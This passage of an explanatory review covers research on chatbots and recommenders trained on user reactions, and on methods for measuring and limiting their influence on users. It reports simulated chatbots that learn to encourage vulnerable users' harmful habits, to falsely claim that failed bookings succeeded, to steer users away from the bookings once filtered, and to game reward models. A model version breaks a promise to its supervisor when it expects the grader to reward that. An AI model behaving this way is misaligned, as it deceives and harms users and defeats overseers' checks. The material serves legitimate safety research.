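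Users in the action-advice conversations are undecided about whether to do something. One of them, stressed by work, asks whether online bingo is a safe way to relax or might lead to worse gambling. After the chatbot replies, another language model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead, and the simulation picks the outcome at random with a probability based on that estimate. If the user goes ahead, they enjoy it, which can raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation.

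In an example with invented ratings, counting the rating of the second reply reverses the ranking of two possible first replies. A candid answer gets a 7, and 20 per cent of users then try bingo. An encouraging answer gets a 6.5, but 60 per cent try it. Users who tried bingo rate the second reply 9, and the others rate it 6. The two ratings therefore add up to an average of 13.6 after the candid answer and 14.3 after the encouraging one.

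| First reply | Rating now | Expected rating later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 7.0 | 6.6 | 13.6 |
| Encouraging | 6.5 | 7.8 | 14.3 |

Training favours the candid answer when it covers a single turn, but the encouraging answer when it covers two. In the real experiment, the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks of harmful actions, and many more users went on to take those actions.

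In the action-advice setting, the chatbot's behaviour works by changing the person, since the higher ratings come from users who have done something they might not have done otherwise. Of the four settings, this one is therefore closest to Russell's argument about recommenders. It is still a weak test, because the researchers made harmful actions turn out well for the user, which they describe as unrealistic. It is also unclear whether encouraging users lowered the chatbot's ratings at first. If users liked the encouragement straight away, single-turn training would have favoured it too.

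When Williams and colleagues trained models on conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable, and harmful behaviour was not significantly more common than with one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as multi-turn methods improve.

### Singling out vulnerable users

Most people would not react well to a therapist who encouraged an addiction, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population in which only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Each opening prompt came with a short profile of the user, like the notes a chatbot's memory feature might keep. The profiles described the vulnerable users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and the other users as independent.

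Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else suitable advice.

A chatbot can learn to encourage vulnerable users even when they are a small minority, because it can treat them differently from other users. Suppose that encouragement raises a vulnerable user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 5. If the chatbot can't tell the two groups apart, encouraging everybody raises the total rating only when more than five-eighths of users are vulnerable. If it can, it raises the total by encouraging only the vulnerable users, however few there are, provided that training includes enough of them to learn from.

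The chatbot can learn the harmful behaviour even when users' profiles don't mention gullibility. In follow-up experiments, half the users were vulnerable. In one of these, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest, and the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful.

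In another follow-up, the opening prompts were identical, so the chatbot had to infer a user's type during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 per cent of those with others. The recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation also began by identifying its users' types, but it then polarised them, whereas this chatbot exploited a weakness that users already had.

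### Remedies that helped in some settings and backfired in others

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. Harmful behaviour fell only a little, even when safety examples made up 75 per cent of the data. But the models scored better on standard safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

The tests for sycophancy and toxicity were, in any case, poor at detecting harmful behaviour. Scores often stayed the same after training on users' reactions. When only 2 per cent of users in the therapy setting were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original, presumably because general test questions rarely contain the cues that trigger the harmful replies.

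The second remedy was to filter the training data with another model, GPT-4o-mini, which removed conversations where the chatbot's behaviour looked harmful. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions tested was best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the problematic material, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that got through.

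In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to discourage users from travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This attempt to change what the user wanted is harder to detect than a lie about the booking.

Reading the model's reasoning may not be a reliable check either. When the researchers had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful encouragement as being good for the user. They call this *motivated reasoning* and warn that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answer.

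### What simulated users can and cannot show

The experiments by Williams and colleagues show that if some users reward harmful replies, a simple training method can teach even a safety-trained model to identify those users and give them such replies. The experiments don't show how many real people reward harmful replies, or whether advice would change real people as it changed the simulated users. The researchers say the 2 per cent result makes the exact share of such users less important. They also thought that repeatedly deploying such a chatbot on real people would be costly and could be unethical.

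Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, measured how much one kind of simulated user differs from the real person. They asked 530 people from 52 countries to talk to four language models and rank them. GPT-4o then simulated each person, using their demographic details and their own descriptions of their values and of how AI should behave.

The simulated users ranked the four models in the same overall order as the real people did, but were much worse at matching individuals. After holding its own conversations, the simulator picked the same favourite as the person it was simulating 32 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69 per cent of the time.

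Flattery also followed a different pattern with simulated users. Among real people, a more sycophantic reply from the model predicted a slightly more sycophantic message from the user, which predicted a more sycophantic reply. With simulated users, the second relationship reversed, so a more sycophantic message from the user predicted a less sycophantic reply from the model. Real people also tended to reciprocate when a model tried to build a friendship, but simulated users didn't.

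A chatbot trained against such a simulator could therefore miss ways of influencing people, or learn ways that work only on the simulator. Kirk and colleagues note that newer simulators are more advanced than theirs, which relied on a written profile. Williams and colleagues also used different models to simulate their users, so the comparison doesn't measure the error in their results.

### Meta's love reactions

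Meta has trained a chatbot on the reactions of real users. People who chat with Meta AI can react to a message with a heart, which the company calls a love reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these hearts as a reward in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*.

Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, which is too few for the chatbot to learn from directly. The engineers collected a million replies, made sure that a tenth of them had hearts, and trained a *reward model* to estimate

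P(heart | up to ten earlier turns, the latest message, the reply).

During training, the chatbot wrote several replies to a message, and the reward model helped to pick the best. This is single-turn training. Separate reward models scored helpfulness and safety, with fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The engineers varied the weight on hearts and gave three versions to randomly chosen users, with at least a million prompts for each:

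| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per 100,000 replies | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Change in helpfulness score | none | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7 per cent with the moderate version (95 per cent confidence interval 0.7 to 18.7) and by 28 per cent with the aggressive one (18.7 to 37.4). The replies became more cheerful, and the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

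The chatbot learned to say goodbye because people often add a heart as they leave. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The chatbot said goodbye whether or not the user was leaving. It sometimes answered a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been, and the aggressive version could repeat "bye" turn after turn when a user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

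Saying "bye" exploits the rating without changing the person. If messages with a goodbye stayed twice as likely to get a heart, the extra goodbyes would raise the total by about 2 per cent, but it rose by 28 per cent. Most of the rise must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone. Some users may have enjoyed that tone, but the drop in the helpfulness score suggests that the replies were not better in every respect.

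A longer horizon would probably discourage early goodbyes, because an ended conversation receives no more hearts. But it could also reward a chatbot for making people attached to it. Han and colleagues suggest exploring retention as a signal in future, but warn that such long-term signals are much harder to predict from a reply.

Retention had already influenced the choice of reward. The engineers compared hearts with thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and found that hearts had the strongest positive link with users returning. A new user whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8 per cent higher odds of being active in the second week. This is a correlation, and people who already liked the chatbot may have both given more hearts and returned more often.

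### How much flattery comes from users' ratings

Kirk and colleagues also retrained a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters on ratings that 1,500 people had given to single replies in 2023. The 530 people who returned two years later preferred the retrained models to the original without knowing which was which.

On a 10-point scale, the retrained models scored 0.50 higher for sycophancy and 0.63 higher for *relationship-seeking* (acting as a friend rather than a tool). Among replies of similar length, people gave higher ratings to those with more of either trait. They rewarded specific, tailored content more strongly, and the models' score for it also rose, by 0.46. Training on the ratings therefore made the models more useful as well as more flattering.

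This is another case of exploiting the rating. Training credited each reply only with its own score, and the experiment didn't look for lasting changes in the users. Flattery tended to build up between the user and the model during a conversation, but the original ratings didn't reward starting that buildup.

However, users' ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy through the training of three openly documented model families, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. It appears to arise mainly before the models are trained on preferences: in pre-training, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and in supervised fine-tuning, when it learns to imitate example answers.

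The two findings are compatible, since ratings can amplify a trait that a model already has. But a developer whose chatbot flatters people can't conclude that it learned to do so from their reactions. Removing the thumbs-up reward might leave much of the flattery in place.

### Rewarding a change in the user's state

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that approval of the next reply is the wrong target when people ask for help with their lives. They want companies to offer an optional mode that aims at outcomes measured days or weeks later, such as less regret and steady progress towards a person's goals. They acknowledge that such outcomes are rare and noisy in the data, which makes credit assignment difficult, and that training therefore tends to rely on whatever signal is plentiful.

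*Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated version of this idea that looks a few messages ahead. The chatbot gives emotional support and is rewarded for improvements in the user's mental state.

The simulator keeps a hidden state with two parts: two numbers for the user's emotions, and a written description of how the user is thinking about the problem. After each reply it updates both and scores them. To judge a reply, the researchers let the conversation continue for up to three more turns and measure the change in each score:

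emotional gain = emotional score h turns later − emotional score now,

and likewise for the cognitive gain, where h is 1, 2 or 3. The reward is a weighted average of the two gains. The simulator assumes that people who are very agitated or very flat need comfort first, while people in between are readier for guidance, and it sets the weights accordingly.

Suppose a distressed user has weights of 0.8 for emotion and 0.2 for thinking. A reply that raises the emotion score by 15 and the thinking score by 4 gets a reward of 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 4 = 12.8. If one score rises and the other falls, the weights become equal, so a reply that raises emotion by 15 but lowers thinking by 9 gets only 3. Under the original weights it would have got 10.2, a much larger reward for comforting the user while confusing them.

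After training on 450 simulated people, a 7-billion-parameter model scored an average of 79 with new simulated people. The original model averaged 59, and the best earlier method averaged 67.

Changing the person is the stated aim here, so the incentive to do so is direct rather than instrumental. Many people who seek emotional support want to feel and think differently, and would welcome such influence if it worked. But the reward is the simulator's score for the user's state, so a model could game it by learning phrases that raise the score without helping anyone. The researchers had people check that the simulator's outputs were reasonable, and the ranking of methods stayed much the same when they ran the simulator on other language models. Neither check shows that a real person would feel better three messages later.

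### Gaming the reward over several turns

Longer conversations might make a reward harder to game, because a trick that works once becomes obvious when the chatbot repeats it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a chatbot that acts as a counsellor. Its reward model predicts which replies clinical psychologists would prefer.

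The researchers began with single-turn training. The reward model's score rose throughout the 200 steps, but the score on a separate test of counselling peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60 per cent of replies opened with "Okay", up from almost none. Many also asked several questions at once.

In the multi-turn version, a simulated patient answered each reply, and the chatbot wrote up to four replies per conversation. The reward was the average score of those replies. The reward model was now given the chatbot's earlier replies, so it could penalise repetition. Much as before, the reward kept rising while the test score first improved and then fell, and some of the same habits reappeared.

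These results give no evidence that the chatbot gained by changing the patient. The patient gives no rating, so changing them could raise the reward only if later replies then scored better. The habits the researchers identified exploit the reward model directly, and most would work on any patient.

Baldo and colleagues had more success with a second language model that read samples of the chatbot's replies during training, looked for suspicious patterns and added a penalty for each. The counselling score then stayed high in both versions. Retraining the reward model on the patterns they had found did not work, because the chatbot developed mostly different ones. Such penalties suit tricks that are visible in the text, but slow influence on a person may leave no phrase to penalise.

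### Learning to please the grader

A model might also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader wants and supplying it. Researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research call this *reward-seeking*. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward-seeking increases during reinforcement learning.

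It is hard to detect because a model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to help its user behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one style of computer code and users prefer another. A second copy read documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies follow the grader, their code will differ in a predictable way:

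gap = rate of style A when the grader prefers A − rate of style A when the grader prefers B.

In both cases users prefer the opposite style, so a positive gap means that the model's style matches the grader's preference rather than theirs. The researchers measured this gap on a log-odds scale, which keeps it comparable when a style is already very common or very rare.

They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a capability-focused training run with no safety training. On average across 14 kinds of coding task, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, how strongly the model favoured one party over the other changed comparatively little. This suggests that training had made the model more responsive to graders in particular rather than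 to authority in general.

Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise:

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it predicted that honesty would be rewarded, and much less honest when it predicted the opposite.

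This kind of reward-seeking exploits the rating. The grader in these tests is an automated program, so the model has no person's preferences to change. The results may still matter for chatbots trained on users' reactions, where the grader is the user or a model that predicts what the user will like. A reward-seeking chatbot could apply what it has learned about pleasing people to situations that never came up in training, including any where changing the user would improve its ratings.

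Højmark and colleagues did not test that. They worked mainly with coding tasks, and they caution that reward-seeking depends on the setting. The same model might reason about its grader when writing code but follow rules of thumb about user satisfaction in an ordinary chat.

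## Measuring and limiting influence on the user

Even one song or answer may slightly change what someone likes or believes, so no recommender or chatbot can leave people exactly as they were. To measure a system's influence, researchers have to compare the user with a *baseline*, how that person would have been under some other arrangement. The choice of baseline matters because engineers who penalise influence train the system to keep people close to it.

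### Four baselines

Consider two users of a video service. Maya moves house, takes up running in a nearby park and becomes interested in running videos, as she would have done whatever the service showed her. Tom opposes a new railway until the service recommends a film that makes a sound case for it, and he changes his mind. We could compare each of them with:

- *their initial preferences*, from when they joined the service;
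- *an inactive system*: the preferences they would have now if the system had done nothing;
- *a random recommender*: the preferences they would have if it had picked items at random;
- *a fully informed user*: the preferences they would have if they could see everything in the catalogue and take it all in.

| Baseline | Maya's interest in running | Tom's change of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | Counts as influence | Counts as influence |
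| Inactive system | Doesn't count | Counts, unless he would have met the argument elsewhere |
| Random recommender | Counts little or not at all | Counts, unless random picks would probably have included the argument |
| Fully informed user | Doesn't count, if full information would not have put her off | Doesn't count, if the argument would still have convinced him |

Initial preferences are the easiest baseline to define, but penalising every departure from them gives a system a reason to stop people changing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this in a small simulated world where a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. The agent's only task was to reach a goal square. When the researchers penalised departures from the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt on its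 way, so the person never ate it. A video service with the same kind of penalty might hide running videos from Maya.

Keeping preferences fixed can also take active steering. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, people's tastes move towards items they like, so even a service that always shows the item closest to someone's tastes shifts them. Suppose tastes and items are compass directions, and the service has one item 20 degrees to the left of the user's tastes and another 40 degrees to the right. If it shows only the nearer item, the user's tastes end up 20 degrees to the left. To hold them in place, it has to show the nearer item about 61 per cent of the time and the farther one the rest of the time, so that the two pulls cancel out. Even then, the user's tastes settle there only if they become less impressionable over time.

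An inactive system is a fairer baseline for Maya, but it can lead an agent to undo the effects of its actions after collecting its reward. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' simulated worlds, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. The agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break. A video service could similarly get its click from Tom and then show him films against the railway to restore his old opinion.

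Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step alone, so the agent is penalised only once for each change. They also project the results of both options forward in time to catch delayed effects. But Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that undoing a change is sometimes right. An agent that opens the front door on its way to the shops should close it again, but the step-by-step comparison gives it no reason to. By the same logic, a service that has misled someone would have no reason to correct the mistake.

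Doing nothing isn't always a safe standard for comparison. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a motorway. Ceasing to reply to someone in distress would be an equally poor standard for a chatbot.

It's also unclear what would count as an inactive recommender. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists a chronological feed, a competitor's recommender and no platform at all among the possibilities. The choice may change how much influence is measured. Replacing Facebook's feed with a chronological one in 2020 had no detectable effect on polarisation, whereas leaving Facebook altogether in 2018 reduced it.

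The random recommender is easier to specify, and a service can test it on a small group of users. It removes the system's choices but keeps the effect of the catalogue, so if most railway films were hostile to the project, most random picks would be too. It isn't neutral in other ways either, since in the model that Dean and Morgenstern build on, showing everyone the same random content is enough to polarise a population.

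Of the four baselines, only the fully informed user can approve of Tom's change of mind because the argument was good, but nobody can observe such a person. In their 2022 work on preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues describe this user as the ideal and use the random recommender as a practical substitute. The substitute loses that advantage, because a comparison with random picks treats a sound film about the railway exactly like a misleading one. Lindner and colleagues point out more generally that a measure of how far the world has moved from a baseline still needs some notion of which changes are bad.

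### When influence counts as manipulation

Definitions of manipulation try to supply that notion. Carroll and colleagues, in the 2023 paper, find four criteria that such definitions combine in different ways:

- *Incentive*: changing the person would increase the reward the system receives in training.
- *Intent*: the system behaves as if it were reasoning or planning about how the influence serves its objective.
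- *Covertness*: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- *Harm*: the person ends up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

Intent in this sense separates systems that reliably act on an incentive to influence people from systems that influence someone by chance. The term applies whether or not the system has a mind. Researchers could test for intent by changing how people respond to the system and checking whether its behaviour adapts to keep its influence.

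A single case can meet some of the criteria and fail others. Suppose a recommender in training tries random items, and one happens to make a user anxious and more likely to click. The influence is incentivised, covert and harmful, but it is accidental, so there is no intent. Carroll and colleagues think a definition that counted this as manipulation would be too broad. By contrast, a program that picks maths exercises for a student systematically earns reward by changing what the student believes, but the student asked for this and benefits from it.

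| | Incentive | Intent | Covert | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random trial that makes a user anxious | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A maths tutor the student asked for | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The simulated recommender that polarised users for clicks | Yes | Probably | Yes | Depends on one's view of polarisation |

Some researchers would class all intentional influence as manipulation, even when it does no harm. That would include maths tutoring, which is useful only if it influences the student.

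Covertness is the most disputed criterion. Carroll and colleagues consider it a likely requirement, arguing that someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applies the criteria to the Act, gives guilt trips as a counterexample, since the target often knows about the influence. Coercion doesn't describe the case well, because Carroll and colleagues define it as leaving someone only one acceptable option, and a person can usually resist a guilt trip. If a companion chatbot told a user how lonely it would be without them, the user could recognise the pressure and log off, but many people would still call the message manipulative.

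Manipulation does not require lies either. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and truthfully tells you about recent crashes. Checking the accuracy of each statement would not catch this.

Judging influence by harm again requires a baseline, since someone has to decide what the person would have been like otherwise. It also mixes the question of whether the result is good with the question of whether the way of influencing people is acceptable. For example, registering people as organ donors unless they opt out greatly increases registrations, largely because people stick with the default. The result may be good, but one can still object that the default bypasses people's deliberation.

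### Predicting preference shifts before release

Myopic training and MONA limit influence by restricting which later rewards the system gets credit for. Carroll and colleagues (2022) let the system plan ahead but penalise the changes it causes in the user. Their method has three steps.

The first step is to learn from past interactions how preferences move. The logs show which items each user saw and which one they chose, but not what they wanted. The researchers therefore train a neural network to estimate each user's preferences from their history, and judge the estimate by how well it predicts the next choice. This requires a *choice model*, a rule that links preferences to choices. Theirs is

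probability of choosing item x ∝ (share of x in the feed) × e^(β × value of x to the user),

where β measures how consistently people choose what they like.

The second step is to simulate a new recommender before release. The recommender proposes items, the trained model predicts the user's choice, and the simulation adds that choice to the history and repeats. Averaging many runs gives a forecast of users' preferences under the new recommender. For users whom an earlier system may already have changed, another network estimates their initial preferences from their later behaviour.

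The third step is to define some *safe shifts* and penalise departures from them. Carroll and colleagues use two: staying at the initial preferences, and changing as one would with a random recommender, which they call *natural preference shifts*. They score every chosen item three times and train the system to maximise the total:

value under current preferences + value under initial preferences + value under natural preferences.

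Suppose a folk fan has come to love heavy metal. A metal track might score 0.9 under the listener's current preferences, 0.1 under their initial ones and 0.2 under their natural ones, for a total of 1.2. If the listener had remained a folk fan, a folk track might have scored 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, for a total of 2.0. The listener is more engaged after the change in taste, but the combined score is higher without it.

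Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. Both tastes and items are directions on a circle, and users start at around 130 degrees. They drift towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy. People with tastes near 270 degrees choose most consistently, which makes them the most profitable to serve. The first test gave the systems access to the users' true dynamics:

| System | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences | Combined |
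|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning got the most engagement by moving users towards 270 degrees. By users' original standards, the items they now chose had almost no value. The myopic system pushed users the same way, but less strongly. With the penalty, reinforcement learning kept users much closer to both safe shifts. It also outscored the penalised myopic system, so in this setting planning ahead helped once the objective penalised changing people. Some totals differ slightly from the sum of their parts because of rounding.

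The penalised system was trained to maximise the combined measure, so its high score mainly shows that the training worked, and doesn't show that the measure captures what is good for users. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but a company might not accept it, because 5.28 is about 30 per cent below 7.49 and also below the myopic system's 5.71.

In a second test, the researchers trained both systems using only a model learned from logs. On the true simulated users, the penalised system scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36, while the learned model's estimates were 15.15 and 7.17. The estimates put the two systems in the right order, but the unpenalised system's estimate was more than twice its true score. A company could therefore use such a model to compare designs, but it would be risky to release a system just because its estimated score passed a fixed threshold.

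The evidence has other limits. The users were simulated, and their preferences responded only to the content of the feed. The researchers built the environment so that reinforcement learning would gain by shifting preferences, and this may not hold for a particular real service. They also trained the model on 7,500 histories from varied policies, many of them close to random, whereas a real service's logs may contain little evidence of how people respond to unfamiliar feeds.

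The assumed choice model is a deeper problem, because different preferences can produce the same choices. If a user picks politics over sport 60 per cent of the time from an evenly mixed feed, the formula fits equally well with a preference gap of 0.4 and β = 1, or a gap of 0.1 and β = 4. The user could have a fairly strong preference for politics and choose erratically, or a slight preference and choose consistently. The gap could therefore fall from 0.4 to 0.1 without changing the clicks, if β rose from 1 to 4 to compensate. The researchers' estimates remained fairly accurate with a moderately wrong choice model, but got worse as the error grew.

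### Removing credit for influence

Engineers can stop rewarding influence instead of penalising it. Farquhar and colleagues do this with *path-specific objectives*. The designers mark part of the environment, such as the user's political beliefs, as delicate. Training then gives an action no credit for reward that comes through changing the delicate part, but still credits the reward it brings in other ways.

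Let U be the total reward, and let Z_a be the delicate state that would follow from action a. Ordinary training and path-specific training then differ in one term:

ordinary: choose a to maximise E[U(a, Z_a)]

path-specific: choose a to maximise E[U(a, Z_d)]

Here Z_d is the delicate state that would have followed from a default action d. Designers can estimate it by simulating a policy they trust, using a rule for how the state usually develops, or assuming the state keeps its current value.

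Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that earns reward by reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no reward but clears the path. The ordinary optimal policy is to push the person and then take the short path, for a total reward of 10.

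The researchers mark the person's position as delicate and calculate rewards as if the person had not moved. The short path is then worth nothing, so the agent takes the long one. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, rewards are calculated with the person in the river, and the agent takes the short path. The agent responds to changes in the person's position but has no incentive to cause them. Similarly, a recommender could follow Maya's new interest in running, whereas a penalty for departing from her initial preferences would discourage this.

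We can apply the method to the service with useful, hook and clickbait items, at γ = 0.9 and starting with a casual user. Freezing the delicate part changes the value of showing each item for ever:

| Item | Ordinary return | Habit and trust both delicate | Only habit delicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Hook | 7.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Clickbait | 2.5 | 7.0 | 2.5 |

Marking the habit as delicate removes the system's incentive to get users hooked. But if the designers also mark trust as delicate, clickbait becomes the best choice, because the objective ignores the clicks the service loses when users stop trusting it. A path-specific objective excludes both gains and losses that come through a delicate state. The designers therefore have to decide for each part of the user's state whether the objective should count effects that come through it. In their recommender simulation,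 Farquhar and colleagues treat preferences, but not loyalty, as delicate, on the view that a service may try to earn loyalty by being good.

The method also doesn't protect users who are already hooked. Their frozen state is "hooked", so hook items are worth 8.0 and useful items 5.0.

### Influence without an incentive

An agent with no incentive to change people can still change them by accident. When Farquhar and colleagues made the ice-cream agent choose its actions at random 10 per cent of the time, it sometimes knocked the person into the river by mistake and then took the short path. Their method therefore depends on the delicate part being *stable*, meaning that accidental actions don't change it, even if deliberate ones can.

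Nobody has shown that people's preferences are stable in this sense. Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in the news simulation that Krueger and colleagues had built, with an outer loop selecting among the recommenders. All three ways of estimating Z_d slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. But the drift continued, and some occurred even when the recommendations were random, because these simulated users become more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender causes more drift than a random one because it keeps showing users the same topics.

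*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a similarly unexpected result from a real short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted short videos of celebrities urging viewers to go to bed. It randomly chose which users got the campaign, so the researchers could compare them with a control group. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and overall use by 2.18 per cent. Use stayed higher for several weeks afterwards.

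Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they wanted. The campaign revealed this demand, and the recommender learned from the responses to keep showing related videos. If they are right, the recommender detected tastes people already had, and a path-specific objective that protected preferences would not have prevented the extra use.

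### A budget for preference change

A third approach sets a limit on influence, whatever its cause. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose an *influence budget*. They compare a system with a baseline policy and define the gap at time t as

Δ(t) = distance between the user's expected preferences under the system and under the baseline.

The system must then satisfy two conditions:

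Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step t.

The first condition limits total influence, and the second is meant to limit its speed. Suppose a user's interest in politics would otherwise have stayed at 40 on a 100-point scale, the budget is B = 25, and δ = 12. If the system raises this interest by 2 points a week, the weekly gaps from 40 are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and their total passes 25 in the fifth week. If it raises the interest by 10 points in the first week and then stops, the gap is 10 every week and the total passes 25 in the third week.

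The second condition does not limit the speed of change. In the example, it allows the sudden jump of 10 points but would forbid the slow rise once it passed 12, because Δ(t) measures the distance from the baseline, not the change since the last step. To limit speed, the condition would have to apply to the change in Δ(t) from one step to the next. The total also keeps growing after the system has stopped changing anyone, so a lasting change uses more of the budget the earlier it happens.

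Expected preferences can also hide a change. If a system is equally likely to move a user's preference from 40 to either 30 or 50, the expected preference stays at 40 and the system uses none of its budget. To catch polarisation, a budget would have to be based on changes in the whole distribution instead of the average.

Kanwal and Tran report no experiments, and they leave B, δ, the distance measure and the baseline open. They suggest that the baseline should depend on the setting, with a human tutor as a possible standard for education. They acknowledge that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when someone's existing preferences are harmful, as in addiction, because help would then count as influence. The budget also can't distinguish a sound argument from a misleading one, though a separate condition in their proposal partly addresses this by requiring that the system not make people's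 factual beliefs less accurate.

### What an operator would have to measure

Each method needs information that an ordinary log of clicks doesn't contain:

| Method | What the operator has to supply |
|---|---|
| Penalty for leaving safe shifts | Logs from varied policies, a tested choice model, and forecasts of preferences under the baseline |
| Path-specific objective | A causal model of the user, measurements of the delicate state, and a decision about what is delicate |
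| Influence budget | Repeated estimates of preferences under both the system and the baseline, a distance measure, and two limits |

An operator could estimate preferences by surveying users and comparing people randomly assigned to the system with people assigned to the baseline. The operator would need roughly 1,100 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 0.12 standard deviations, about the size of the larger attitude effects on X, and about 6,300 in each group for a shift of 0.05. The surveys would also have to run long enough to show whether an effect lasts. Luo and colleagues could not have seen that theirs did if they had stopped tracking users when the campaign ended.

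Even a large, long trial may mislead about the effects of a full launch. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) explains that a recommender tested on a small share of users learns from data still largely shaped by the old system. If it were launched to everyone, users, creators and the supply of content would all adapt to it. For example, a recommender that favours angry videos may look fairly harmless in a 1 per cent trial because few creators have started making them.

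A path-specific objective is harder still to check. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't generally identify reward that arrives through a particular route over several steps. Designers have to estimate it in a simulation, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on their assumptions about how people change.

Outsiders can do little of this without a company's permission, and in their 2023 paper Carroll and colleagues point out that a company has little reason to allow research that might show it manipulates its users. They suggest that platforms ask people what influence they want, for instance how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and take the answers into account. Platforms would then have a target based on users' own wishes, though a company that earns more when people stay longer may not want to follow it.

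## Whose evaluation counts when the user changes

Asking people what influence they want gives designers a fixed target only if the answers stay the same. Someone who hopes to spend less time on a service next month may, after a month of good recommendations, be glad to have spent more. Designers then have to decide whether the earlier or the later answer counts, and the size of the summed reward doesn't settle it.

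### Teaching and hooking with the same numbers

Suppose a tutoring program can give a student either quiz games or dull exercises, and earns a reward of 1 for each task the student completes. A reluctant student completes half of the games but only 30 per cent of the exercises. But one exercise makes the student keen, and from then on the student completes 80 per cent of exercises.

These are the same probabilities as in the hook example, with games replacing useful items and exercises replacing hook items, so the optimal policy at γ = 0.9 again changes the user, here by setting exercises. Most people would still call this teaching and the original example hooking, because they care about things the reward leaves out, such as whether the student wanted to learn and what the exercises are good for.

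Real tutors also set out to change their users. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a trial with 770 high-school students in Taipei who took a five-month programming course. For a randomly chosen group, a reinforcement learning program picked the difficulty of each practice problem. The others worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. Both groups had the same lessons and the same chatbot to help them.

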